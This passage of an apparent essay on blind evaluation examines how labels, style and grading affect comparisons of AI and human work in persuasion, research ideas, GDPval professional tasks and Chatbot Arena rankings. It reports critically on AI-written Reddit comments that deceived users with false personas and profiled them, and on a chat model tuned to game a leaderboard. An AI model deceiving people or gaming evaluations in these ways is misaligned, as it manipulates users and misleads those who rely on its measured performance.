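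Other placebo experiments have had mixed results. Von Felten and colleagues cite one in which people reacted faster when they believed an AI was helping, and another in which people felt they had done better but made just as many errors. Persuasion researchers have no equivalent of the clicking test, because an opinion has no objective score apart from what people say and do.

### The covert Reddit experiment

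The surest way to avoid demand effects is to study people who don't know they are in an experiment. Researchers at the University of Zurich did this between late 2024 and early 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. The team's accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them. Users award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view, so the researchers could count successes without a survey. According to a draft of the results, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones.

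The users did not know they were in a study, so they could not have awarded deltas to please the researchers. Even a good cover story cannot guarantee this, because participants still know that a researcher will read their answers. But deltas are an imperfect measure of persuasion. They are public, the forum encourages users to award them, and some users may do so for effort or courtesy. The comparison with people was also weak, because the human comments came from whoever happened to reply, and many of those users may have been making a quick objection rather than seriously trying to change someone's mind.

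The users had not agreed to take part, and the forum's rules did not allow undisclosed AI comments. Some of the accounts falsely claimed personal experience, including as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Software also inferred some users' age, gender and politics from their earlier posts to tailor the replies. After the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and Reddit banned the researchers. The team decided not to publish, so the result least exposed to demand effects never went through peer review.

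## Research ideas: blind review and then execution

Researchers can test blind ratings of research ideas, unlike ratings of poems, by carrying out the ideas and seeing whether they work. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), a Stanford University team found that experts who did not know the source rated an AI's ideas as more novel than other experts' ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the same researchers had people carry out some of the ideas, and the AI's lead disappeared.

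### Matching the ideas and rewriting their style

The ideas concerned better ways of prompting language models. Si and colleagues recruited 49 researchers to write ideas and 79 to review them. They recruited through professional Slack channels, Twitter and a conference where they wore T-shirts with sign-up links. Candidates needed at least one paper at a major AI conference or journal. Each writer had ten days and received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five ideas that reviewers scored highest. Reviewers received $25 per review.

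The team offered seven topics, such as reducing social bias or writing better computer code, because people and AI might otherwise pick different subjects, and reviewers might find some subjects more exciting. Each time a writer chose a topic, the team generated an AI idea on the same one. The writers and the AI followed the same template, which ran from a problem statement to a fallback plan.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the AI's ideas. For each topic, it read related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct, then ranked them by comparing them in pairs. One set of AI ideas contained those the model ranked highest. Si picked another set by hand from the same output.

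A language model then rewrote every idea in the same style. Its instructions were to change only the wording and formatting, replacing informal phrases and using the same numbered sections and bullet points throughout. Si checked that each rewritten human idea kept its original content.

Rewriting hides the cues that practised readers use most, such as vocabulary and layout. It also stops reviewers from rewarding good prose instead of a good idea. But it can distort the comparison, because researchers may show their expertise in how they phrase a plan, and a model that smooths the wording can make a vague step sound definite. Rewriting also makes the human ideas read like a language model's writing. Reviewers who noticed this might attribute every idea to AI. Their guesses would then be no better than chance, but they might give both sides lower scores. The alternative is to leave the text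 alone and adjust for style statistically, as some chatbot rankings do.

In a small test of the rewriting, expert judges who tried to tell AI ideas from human ones were right 50% of the time. If the test contained equal numbers of each, that is a blinding index of 0. But length remained a clue, since the AI's ideas averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902. The titles may also have given the source away. Si and colleagues list eight randomly selected projects from the follow-up, five of them based on AI ideas. All five AI titles, but none of the three human ones, have an invented three-word name, a colon and an explanation, as in "Differential Confidence Mapping: Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models".

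### The scores before anyone tried the ideas

Two to four reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10. None came from the writer's institution, and every reviewer saw at least one human idea and one AI idea.

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas ranked by the AI | AI ideas picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
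| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI's lead in novelty was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. This makes it more robust than many of the results on poetry and fiction, where a few unusual texts could account for the gap. The AI scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference was not significant.

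The human ideas used for comparison were only moderately strong. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea after joining the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The AI therefore beat experts' typical ideas, not their best. Reviewers also disagreed a great deal. When the team used half of the reviewers to identify the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the same measure, reviewers agreed 66% of the time for papers at one large AI conference and 72% at another.

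Twenty-four of the reviewers had a stake in the result because they had also written ideas and could win the bonus. They never reviewed their own idea, but they could gain by marking down a rival's. Marking down rivals would have helped the AI only if these reviewers could tell which ideas were human, so the rewriting also helped guard against this bias.

### Carrying out the ideas

For the follow-up, Si and colleagues recruited researchers to carry out the ideas. The researchers chose topics they knew, and the team randomly assigned each researcher a human or an AI idea without revealing its source. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a paper of at least four pages, for $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. Forty-three people finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas, after working an average of 103 hours. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code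 blind, writing 181 reviews.

This design also improved the blinding. Human researchers produced the papers for both the AI and the human ideas, so a reviewer could no longer recognise an AI idea from the way an AI had written it up.

| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas: before → after | AI ideas: before → after | Extra fall for AI ideas | P value for the extra fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 | 0.025 |
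| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 | 0.004 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores on all four, but none of these differences was significant when each idea counted once. Some were significant when every review counted separately, but that method overstates the evidence. The follow-up therefore shows that the AI's advantage did not last, but it does not establish that the human ideas were better.

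### Why careful blinding was not enough

The reviewers of the written ideas had to guess whether each one would lead to good research, which is what makes a research idea good. One reviewer spoke favourably of an AI idea "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", but added that the method might not work at all. Such guesses can be wrong even when blinding keeps the idea's source from influencing them.

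The reviewers also gave little weight to practical problems. Their overall scores correlated strongly with their excitement scores (0.85) and barely with their feasibility scores (0.10). When reviewers had results to read, they commented much more on weak baselines, missing analyses, high computing costs and whether the method had beaten simpler ones. Scores before execution mostly predicted scores after it poorly. AI ideas rated more exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

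Even the novelty score fell by a point, although trying an idea does not make it less original. Reviewers may have found a method less novel once they saw what it involved, or a disappointing result may have led them to lower all their scores. The original finding still supports a narrower claim, that reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ones before anyone carried them out.

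Reviews of finished projects are also a proxy, because a four-page paper may impress reviewers and lead to no further work. *HindSight* (2026) instead used later publications as the outcome. Among 200 AI ideas, those that an AI judge rated as more novel were less likely to match papers that researchers later published (a correlation of −0.29). The publication measure is itself biased against good ideas that nobody else has had yet.

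### Objections to the follow-up

One objection is that the researchers who carried out the ideas may have made the AI's ideas worse. They made about three changes to each idea, whether it came from an AI or a human. Si and colleagues allowed changes to experimental details but not to the method, and they ended one project because the idea was so vague that the researcher had to invent the method. But the AI often proposed expensive studies with human participants. One of its ideas, about cultural differences, included ratings by native speakers, which reviewers of the idea had liked. The researcher used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers dropped human evaluations in this way from six AI ideas and no human ones. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

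Poor execution is also an unlikely explanation. Researchers spent fewer hours on the AI's ideas (an average of 94, compared with 113 for the human ideas), but reviewers gave both sets of projects the same average score for code quality and nearly the same score for faithfulness to the original idea.

The small sample of 43 projects is a more serious problem, because chance could have affected which ideas people carried out. There is some sign that it did. The AI ideas in the follow-up had started 1.17 points ahead of the human ones on expected effectiveness, compared with about 0.4 points in the full set. When reviewers agree as little as these did, unusually high scores tend to fall at the next review, regardless of how the projects went. If the lead had started at 0.4 points, the AI ideas' scores would have fallen about 1.1 points more than the human ideas' scores, instead of 1.8. The AI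 ideas' lead in novelty had been typical of the full set, so this kind of luck does not explain why that lead fell.

Finally, the ideas came from a 2024 model and concerned only prompting, which suits projects of a few months, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about current models or other sciences. The lesson about method applies to any model, because reviewers of an unexecuted plan have to guess how it will turn out.

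### AI-written papers and proposals in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have told reviewers different things about whether the work came from a person or an AI. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe The AI Scientist, a system that chooses a research idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. They submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that the reviewers knew some of the 43 submissions might be by AI but not which ones, and that they could decline to review such papers. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6. The team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, but the organisers said that they would in all likelihood have accepted it otherwise. The other two papers did not meet the bar for acceptance.

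The warning may have made reviewers suspicious, but only three of the 43 papers were AI-generated, so a reviewer with a vague suspicion would usually have been wrong. The right to decline could have favored the AI papers by removing the reviewers most hostile to AI. The bigger limitation is that the team picked the most promising outputs at each stage, and the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. The result shows that the system could produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not that it usually did. Yamada and colleagues themselves judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

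*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) used a lighter form of style rewriting. The study compared one-page plans for eight projects, with one plan by a researcher and three by mid-2025 AI models for each project. ChatGPT corrected the grammar of the human plans but otherwise changed as little as possible. Four reviewers, who were also authors on the paper, guessed the source of each plan before scoring it. They correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, which gives blinding indices of 0.58 and 0.44. They mentioned clues that a grammar check doesn't remove, such as citations and insiders' jargon in the human plans and round-number timelines in the AI plans.

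The reviewers gave AI and human plans nearly the same average score, 3.51 and 3.52 out of 5. With an average blinding index of 0.51, about half of any label effect would have entered those scores, so the tie could hide a modest lead for either side. The tie also depended on a few weak human plans. The reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, but one poor human plan, which scored 2.4, lowered the human average considerably.

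In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reviewers 192 documents without naming their source and asked them to guess it. Half were proposals by six AI models and half were research papers from 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was smallest for presentation (58 for the proposals, 63 for the papers) and largest for expected success (50 and 71). The reviewers were therefore sceptical of the AI proposals on the same quality that had disappointed in the Stanford follow-up.

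Their scepticism may be partly a label effect. They judged 86% of the AI's proposals to be AI-generated, but also 39% of the papers. Because they could answer "unsure", the exact blinding indices are unknown, but they are at least 0.73 for the proposals and at most 0.22 for the papers. The comparison also put the AI at a disadvantage. Researchers had already carried out the ideas in the papers and found them worth publishing, whereas nobody had tested the AI's proposals. Several of the models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, were also not their makers' strongest.

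Ordinary peer review is a less controlled test, in which reviewers usually aren't told which papers an AI wrote. The company behind the Pangram detector found several hundred fully AI-generated papers among ICLR 2026 submissions. Papers with more AI text tended to receive lower scores. Reviewers may have recognised and penalised the AI's prose, or weaker papers may contain more of it.

### Reviewers who use AI

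The results of blind review also depend on whether the reviewers are people or AI models. When Liu and colleagues gave the physics plans to Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, both models identified the source of all 32 and scored the AI's plans almost a point higher than the human ones. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split over 70 research proposals by student teams that had worked either with an AI or only with each other. Human reviewers scored the two groups about equally, while GPT-4.1 favoured the teams that had used AI.

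A reviewer who has a chatbot write the review may therefore bring in a preference that human reviewers do not share. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML, another large machine learning conference, that randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed limited help. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using one. The policy made almost no difference to paper scores, but the comparison probably understates the effect of AI use on reviews because many reviewers ignored the ban.

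Labels can bias AI reviewers in the opposite direction. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) gave six of them identical papers with different statements about how the authors had used AI. A statement that AI had assisted had no clear effect, but there was some evidence that the reviewers marked a paper down if it credited the work to an AI agent or author. Every paper carried such a credit at Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research led openly by AI. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that three AI reviewers assessed all 253 complete submissions and human experts read only the 79 with the highest scores.

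## Professional work: the GDPval comparisons

GDPval is OpenAI's test of how well AI models do the work of professionals such as lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. Expert graders compared AI and human work on the same tasks (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). The best model at launch matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons, and by February 2026 a newer model had done so in 74%. OpenAI did little to stop graders from recognising an AI's style.

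### How GDPval works

GDPval covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, the team chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mainly on a computer.

Professionals in each occupation then wrote tasks based on their own work. They needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan. In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm must turn two investigators' field reports into a report on an insurance claim. The full set contains 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. The published results use 220 of them, five for each occupation.

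The graders, who were experts in the same occupation as the task, saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which they ranked. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the person who wrote the task also produced the human work, and graders classed the AI's work as better than, as good as or worse than it. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders assessed each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

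OpenAI argues that statistics on AI adoption lag years behind what the technology can do, and that exam-style tests miss most of what people do at work. Expert graders can also judge layout, style and relevance, which an answer key cannot capture. None of the GDPval paper's authors graded the work or produced the human work used for comparison, which avoids one fault of the Reddit and Hannover studies of medical answers. OpenAI has a stake in the result because it made four of the seven models it tested at launch, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 performed best.

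### How ties change the result

*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the full results for two later OpenAI models. The first three rows of this table are the graders' verdicts, and the others are scores calculated from those verdicts in different ways.

| | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's work better | 60% | 50% |
| Tie | 14% | 21% |
| Human's work better | 26% | 29% |
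| AI's score if ties count as successes | 74% | 71% |
| AI's score if ties count as half | 67% | 60.5% |
| Human's score if ties count as successes | 40% | 50% |

The two models look almost equal if ties count as successes, but GPT-5.2 Pro won outright 10 percentage points more often. The last row applies OpenAI's method to the professionals, counting ties as successes for them. They matched or beat GPT-5.2 half the time, even though it matched or beat them 71% of the time.

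When ties count as successes, two equally good sides both score above 50% if there are any ties. For example, if 20% of comparisons are ties and each side wins 40%, both sides score 60%. The break-even score is 50% plus half the share of ties, which is 57% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 60.5% for GPT-5.2. Both models scored well above their break-even scores.

Claude Opus 4.1 was further below parity at launch than its score of 47.6% suggests, because OpenAI's method counts ties as wins. The paper's text doesn't give the share of ties. If it was 10%, Claude won 37.6% of comparisons outright, and its break-even score under OpenAI's method would be 55%. Counting ties as half would give Claude 42.6%. Whatever the share of ties, graders preferred the professionals' work in the other 52.4% of comparisons. That majority is hard to reconcile with the Axios headline *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at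 office work* (2025).

Counting ties as successes is still defensible. Brand and Burnham consider it the most informative measure because some tasks leave little room to improve on the human's work. An employer may also be satisfied with work that is merely as good. But the measure shows how often the AI's work is good enough, not whether the AI or the human does better work.

### How far the graders agreed

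Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the human's. They measured agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores, so agreement is 100% if both give the same verdict, 50% if only one calls a tie and 0% if they prefer opposite sides. Agreement averaged 71%.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because graders who answered at random would agree at least half the time on this measure, and more often about a weak model. In the paper, GPT-4o has a win rate of 12.5%. If there were no ties, two graders who each picked GPT-4o's work at random 12.5% of the time would agree in 78% of cases (0.875² + 0.125²). Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the least capable models. They attribute this to weak work being easier to distinguish from the human's, but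 chance would produce some of the higher agreement.

Disagreement of this kind does not favour either side when the two are equally good. When one side is clearly better, random verdicts pull the result towards 50%, so they may have made the weakest models look better than they are and the strongest look worse.

### What graders could recognise

Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left style and content unchanged. They acknowledge that graders may have been able to identify the source. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

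Formatting was another possible clue that work was by an AI. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files eliminated the squares, cut the share of PowerPoint files with such errors to 64% and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. As with the fine-tuned fiction, the win rate may have risen both because the work was better and because graders were less able to tell that an AI had made it.

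Graders could also have identified the human's work by noticing which document reappeared. The team measured grading time from the first time each expert graded a task, which implies that some experts graded the same task more than once. Each task had only one piece of human work, and different graders assessed each AI attempt, so a document that reappeared beside a new one was probably the human's.

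The paper doesn't report graders' guesses about whether a person or an AI did the work, so there is no blinding index. We can infer that blinding failed wherever Grok named itself and was probably imperfect elsewhere, but not how often graders recognised the AI's work or whether they marked it up or down when they did. A later version of the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues states that everyone who took part knew the project's purpose, which could have produced a demand effect. The graders were also judging a machine that might replace people in their own occupation, although their pay did not depend on the results.

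The size of the possible error depends on how often graders recognised the AI's work and how much that affected their grades. In Haverals and Martin's test of literary pastiche, correctly labelling GPT-4's text lowered its result by about 7 percentage points. The next table shows what Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% would have been under perfect blinding, using assumed blinding indices and assuming that professional graders react just as strongly, in one direction or the other.

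| Assumed blinding index | If graders penalised AI work they recognised | If graders favoured AI work they recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 0.5 | 51.1% | 44.1% |
| 1 | 54.6% | 40.6% |

A modest preference among graders could therefore have moved Claude's score across the 50% line used in the headlines, but the same preference would not overturn the result for GPT-5.2 Pro. Even if graders recognised its work every time and favoured it by 7 points, perfect blinding would lower its score only from 74% to 67%, still above 50%.

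Some evidence suggests that experts had no strong bias against AI work. Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and asked how serious its failures were. The answer options referred to the "model completion", so these experts apparently knew which work was the AI's. They still judged it better than the human's in about 23% of cases, roughly what the team would expect from ordinary disagreement between graders. If knowing which work was the AI's had strongly biased them against it, this figure should have been lower. But experts were not randomly assigned to see labelled or unlabelled work, and the original graders may have recognised the AI's work too.

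The graders' written reasons leave more room for bias. A model sorted them into specific faults, such as missing content or broken formatting. Claude lost 52% of its comparisons, but its faults add up to only about 15% of its samples. In many of the remaining losses, the human's work may have been better in ways these categories did not cover, such as depth or judgment. Graders may also have reacted to features that looked AI-generated.

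### One professional per task

The task writers, who also produced the human work, had some advantages over the AI. They had based each request on work they had done before and knew exactly what they wanted, whereas the AI had only the text of the request. Reviewers also checked each task about five times on average, and the writers revised it in response.

The writers' incentives may have worked against quality. They earned at least $40 an hour, depending on occupation and experience. The team occasionally offered bonuses for completing more work, subject to quality checks, but the paper mentions no bonus for producing better work than the AI. The seven-hour average is an estimate based on hours that the writers reported and other experts checked, not a time limit that both sides faced.

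Each task has one human deliverable, so a weak or brilliant one affects all nine comparisons for each model. Results for an individual occupation rest on five pieces of human work, so they are weak evidence of whether AI is better at, say, accounting than at nursing.

GDPval lacks a comparison between two professionals. If a second lawyer had completed a task the first lawyer wrote, working only from the written request, graders might well have preferred the first lawyer's version more often than not. In that case, an AI that scored below break-even could still be as good as an independent professional. Having the same graders judge a second professional's work would measure the writer's advantage directly and make it harder to identify the human's work by elimination.

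In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues argue that comparisons between people and AI are not meaningful without better human baselines and fuller reporting of them. The later version of the GDPval paper partly addresses this by describing recruitment, training and pay.

### Tasks without a workplace

Each task is one-shot, meaning the AI receives a complete request and submits its work without asking questions or getting feedback. Graders considered 89% of the requests well specified. The tasks exclude proprietary software, communication with colleagues and knowledge that a worker would gain only on the job.

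These conditions help the AI. When the team cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse and had trouble working out the context. Models also won less often on longer tasks.

Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores would show that AI can carry out tasks someone has defined for it, not that it can replace a worker. They compare GDPval with the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects that took people 29 hours on average. In February 2026, the top score was 4% on the Remote Labor Index and 74% on GDPval. The freelance projects are mostly multimedia work, such as animation and product design, which models were weak at, so the gap reflects the type of work as well as its length.

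They also raise two concerns about the grading. First, OpenAI has not explained how it gets graders to judge as a paying client would, rather than by superficial features. Second, about 5% of the tasks are set in a period that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened. This could slightly inflate the scores of newer models relative to older ones.

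Other critics object to GDPval's choice of work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that it is a mistake to base a test on shares of GDP or official lists of occupations, because they expect AI revenue to be concentrated in a few fields. The best model scores 12% on their rival test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. This does not contradict GDPval's result, because GDPval uses a different standard, which is whether a model's work beats one professional's finished document.

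### Versions graded by AI

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less than they agreed with each other. Chance alone would produce at least 50% agreement, so those 5 points are a sizeable share of the agreement above chance. The automated grader agreed with the experts least on work by OpenAI's own strongest models, and it could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. OpenAI does not use it to replace experts.

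The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a separate version, GDPval-AA, in which AI judges compare models' work in pairs. The firm converts the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a larger gap between two models means the higher-rated one is more likely to win. The table lists the top result for each version, and only the first two rows share a scale.

| Date | Version | Judges | Top model | Score |
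|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GDPval | Experts | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% wins or ties |
| February 2026 | GDPval | Experts | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% wins or ties |
| June 2026 | GDPval-AA v2 | AI models | Claude Fable 5 | 1818 Elo |
| November 2026 | GDPval-AA v2.1 | AI models | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 Elo |

The first GDPval-AA used a single judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and included no human work. The June 2026 revision, described in systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, introduced a panel of three AI judges and set the Elo rating of professionals' work at about 1000. Under the usual Elo formula, Claude Fable 5's rating of 1818 implies that it would beat a professional about 99% of the time, and GPT-5.5's rating of 1531 implies about 95%. Four months earlier, experts' judgments had given GPT-5.2 Pro a win rate of 67%, with ties counted as half.

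Better models probably explain part of that jump. In the June version, models also had different tools and up to 250 steps per task, and AI judges may favour AI work, as they did with the physics research plans. Ratings are also less certain when the gap is this wide, because a few wins by the weaker side would change them a lot. To separate these causes, experts would have to grade the same files as the AI judges.

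GDPval-AA v2.1 no longer ties its scale to human work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets a DeepSeek model at 1600 instead, so Claude Opus 5.5's score compares it with other models, not with professionals. Its first place among those models is also uncertain. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857, Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1830, each with a margin of error of about 25 points. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

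## Chatbot rankings: style, order and AI judges

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by blind votes from the public. It compares models only with each other, so it can't show whether AI does better work than people. But its votes are pairwise comparisons like those in many studies of AI and human work, and there are enough of them to measure biases that researchers with a dozen judges could only suspect.

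### From votes to scores

A visitor to Arena types a request and sees answers from two unnamed models. After the visitor votes, the site names the models (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, 2026). Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described the method in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), when the site had collected over 240,000 votes. Voters can sometimes recognise a model, and some try to make it reveal its name. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena uses an AI classifier to find and discard conversations in which voters try this, which account for less than 4% of votes.

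A simple win rate would flatter a model that mostly faced weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number for skill. If a and b are the skills of models A and B, and P is the probability that A wins, then

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a − b

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a win, which is 0 when both sides are equally likely to win. A computer finds the skills that best fit all the votes at once. This allows two models to be compared without a direct matchup, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. Arena then converts the skills to an Elo-style scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

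### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters may choose an answer because it is longer or has more headings. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that then ran the site added these features to the equation:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a − b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄

Each z measures how far the two answers differ in one of four features (length, headers, bold text or lists), and each w is a weight for how much that feature sways voters. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. A 20-word difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then put all four features on a common scale to compare their weights.

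This invented example uses length as the only feature and leaves out that last step. Model A beats model B in 57% of battles, so the log-odds are ln(0.57 ÷ 0.43), or 0.28. A always writes 600 words and B always writes 400, so z is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2. Suppose the weight for length is 2. Length then contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 to the log-odds, so the difference in skill is 0.28 − 0.4 = −0.12. At equal length, A would win 47% of the time. On Arena's scale, adjusting for length turns A's 49-point lead into a 21-point deficit.

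The weight comes from battles across the whole site. Most models write more for some requests than for others, so the regression can show whether a model wins more often when its answer is unusually long compared with its opponent's.

In the real data, length had a weight of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold text had weights of 0.031 or less. If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer would win 56% of the time against an equally good opponent. Formatting mattered more when LMSYS left length out of the regression, with the weight for lists rising to 0.111. Answers with many lists also tend to be long, so the regression can't cleanly separate the two effects.

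The table shows how some models' ranks changed in August 2024 when LMSYS controlled for all four features. Hard prompts are a more demanding subset of requests.

| Model | Rank for all prompts | Rank for hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
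| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Two small, cheap models fell furthest in rank. The drops look larger than they are, because models with similar scores share a rank (five were tied for sixth place overall) and a small change in score can move a model several places. Still, anyone who read the original ranking as a measure of capability would have judged Grok-2 mini as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

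Arena later controlled for emoji and tone as well. For *Sentiment Control*, it used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone of each model's replies. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, by 54% to 46%, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them. With these controls added, Grok-3 fell in the ranking and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

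### Is style a nuisance or part of quality?

Length and layout are part of the work, so their influence on votes belongs to the output effect. Whether to subtract that influence depends on what the ranking is for.

One reason to subtract the effect of style is that voters can be too easily impressed. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, gave crowd workers, experts and AI judges answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Arena voters also have little reason to check facts, since many requests are tests or idle curiosity and nothing depends on the reply. Another reason is that a developer can train a model to write longer, more cheerful answers in much less time than it takes to make the model better at mathematics.

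However, some answers are long because they are good. A reply that works through a problem step by step is longer than one that only states the result, and more useful to someone who wants to understand it. The regression can't separate this useful detail from padding. If good answers tend to be long, it will attribute some of their quality to length and underrate the models that wrote them. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, calling its analysis observational, and said it hoped to run randomised trials. In such a trial, researchers would vary the length or layout of the same answer and see how the votes changed.

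The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style influenced votes differently when models searched the web, and it returned to the plain Bradley-Terry model for that leaderboard while it studied why. A single set of style weights for coding, poetry and medical questions is bound to be wrong for some of them.

A company choosing a chatbot for its customers should probably look at the uncontrolled ranking, because its customers will see the headings too. The controlled ranking is more useful to someone who wants to know which model reasons best, though it doesn't measure accuracy either. It estimates which answer voters would choose if both were equally long and similarly formatted, and voters can still choose a well-written answer that is wrong. A large gap between a model's two ranks suggests that much of its appeal comes from presentation.

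### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, said that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the site, by then called LMArena. That score was enough for second place, but the experimental version was not the one Meta had released.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji. LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta denied a separate accusation, that it had trained its models on test questions. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like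 me what to do* reports that months later Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". According to LeCun, the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Controlling for style moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth, still far above the other version's 32nd place, so the adjustment for length and formatting explained little of the difference between them. Tone probably explained some of the rest, because the experimental version also fell when Arena controlled for tone and emoji. People may also have preferred its answers for other reasons. The Decoder notes that scores were often close together and that some older models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic, so the fall of 30 places was less serious than it sounds.

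The voters in this case were blind and may have judged the answers they saw sincerely. The mistake was treating one model's score as the score of a different model.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

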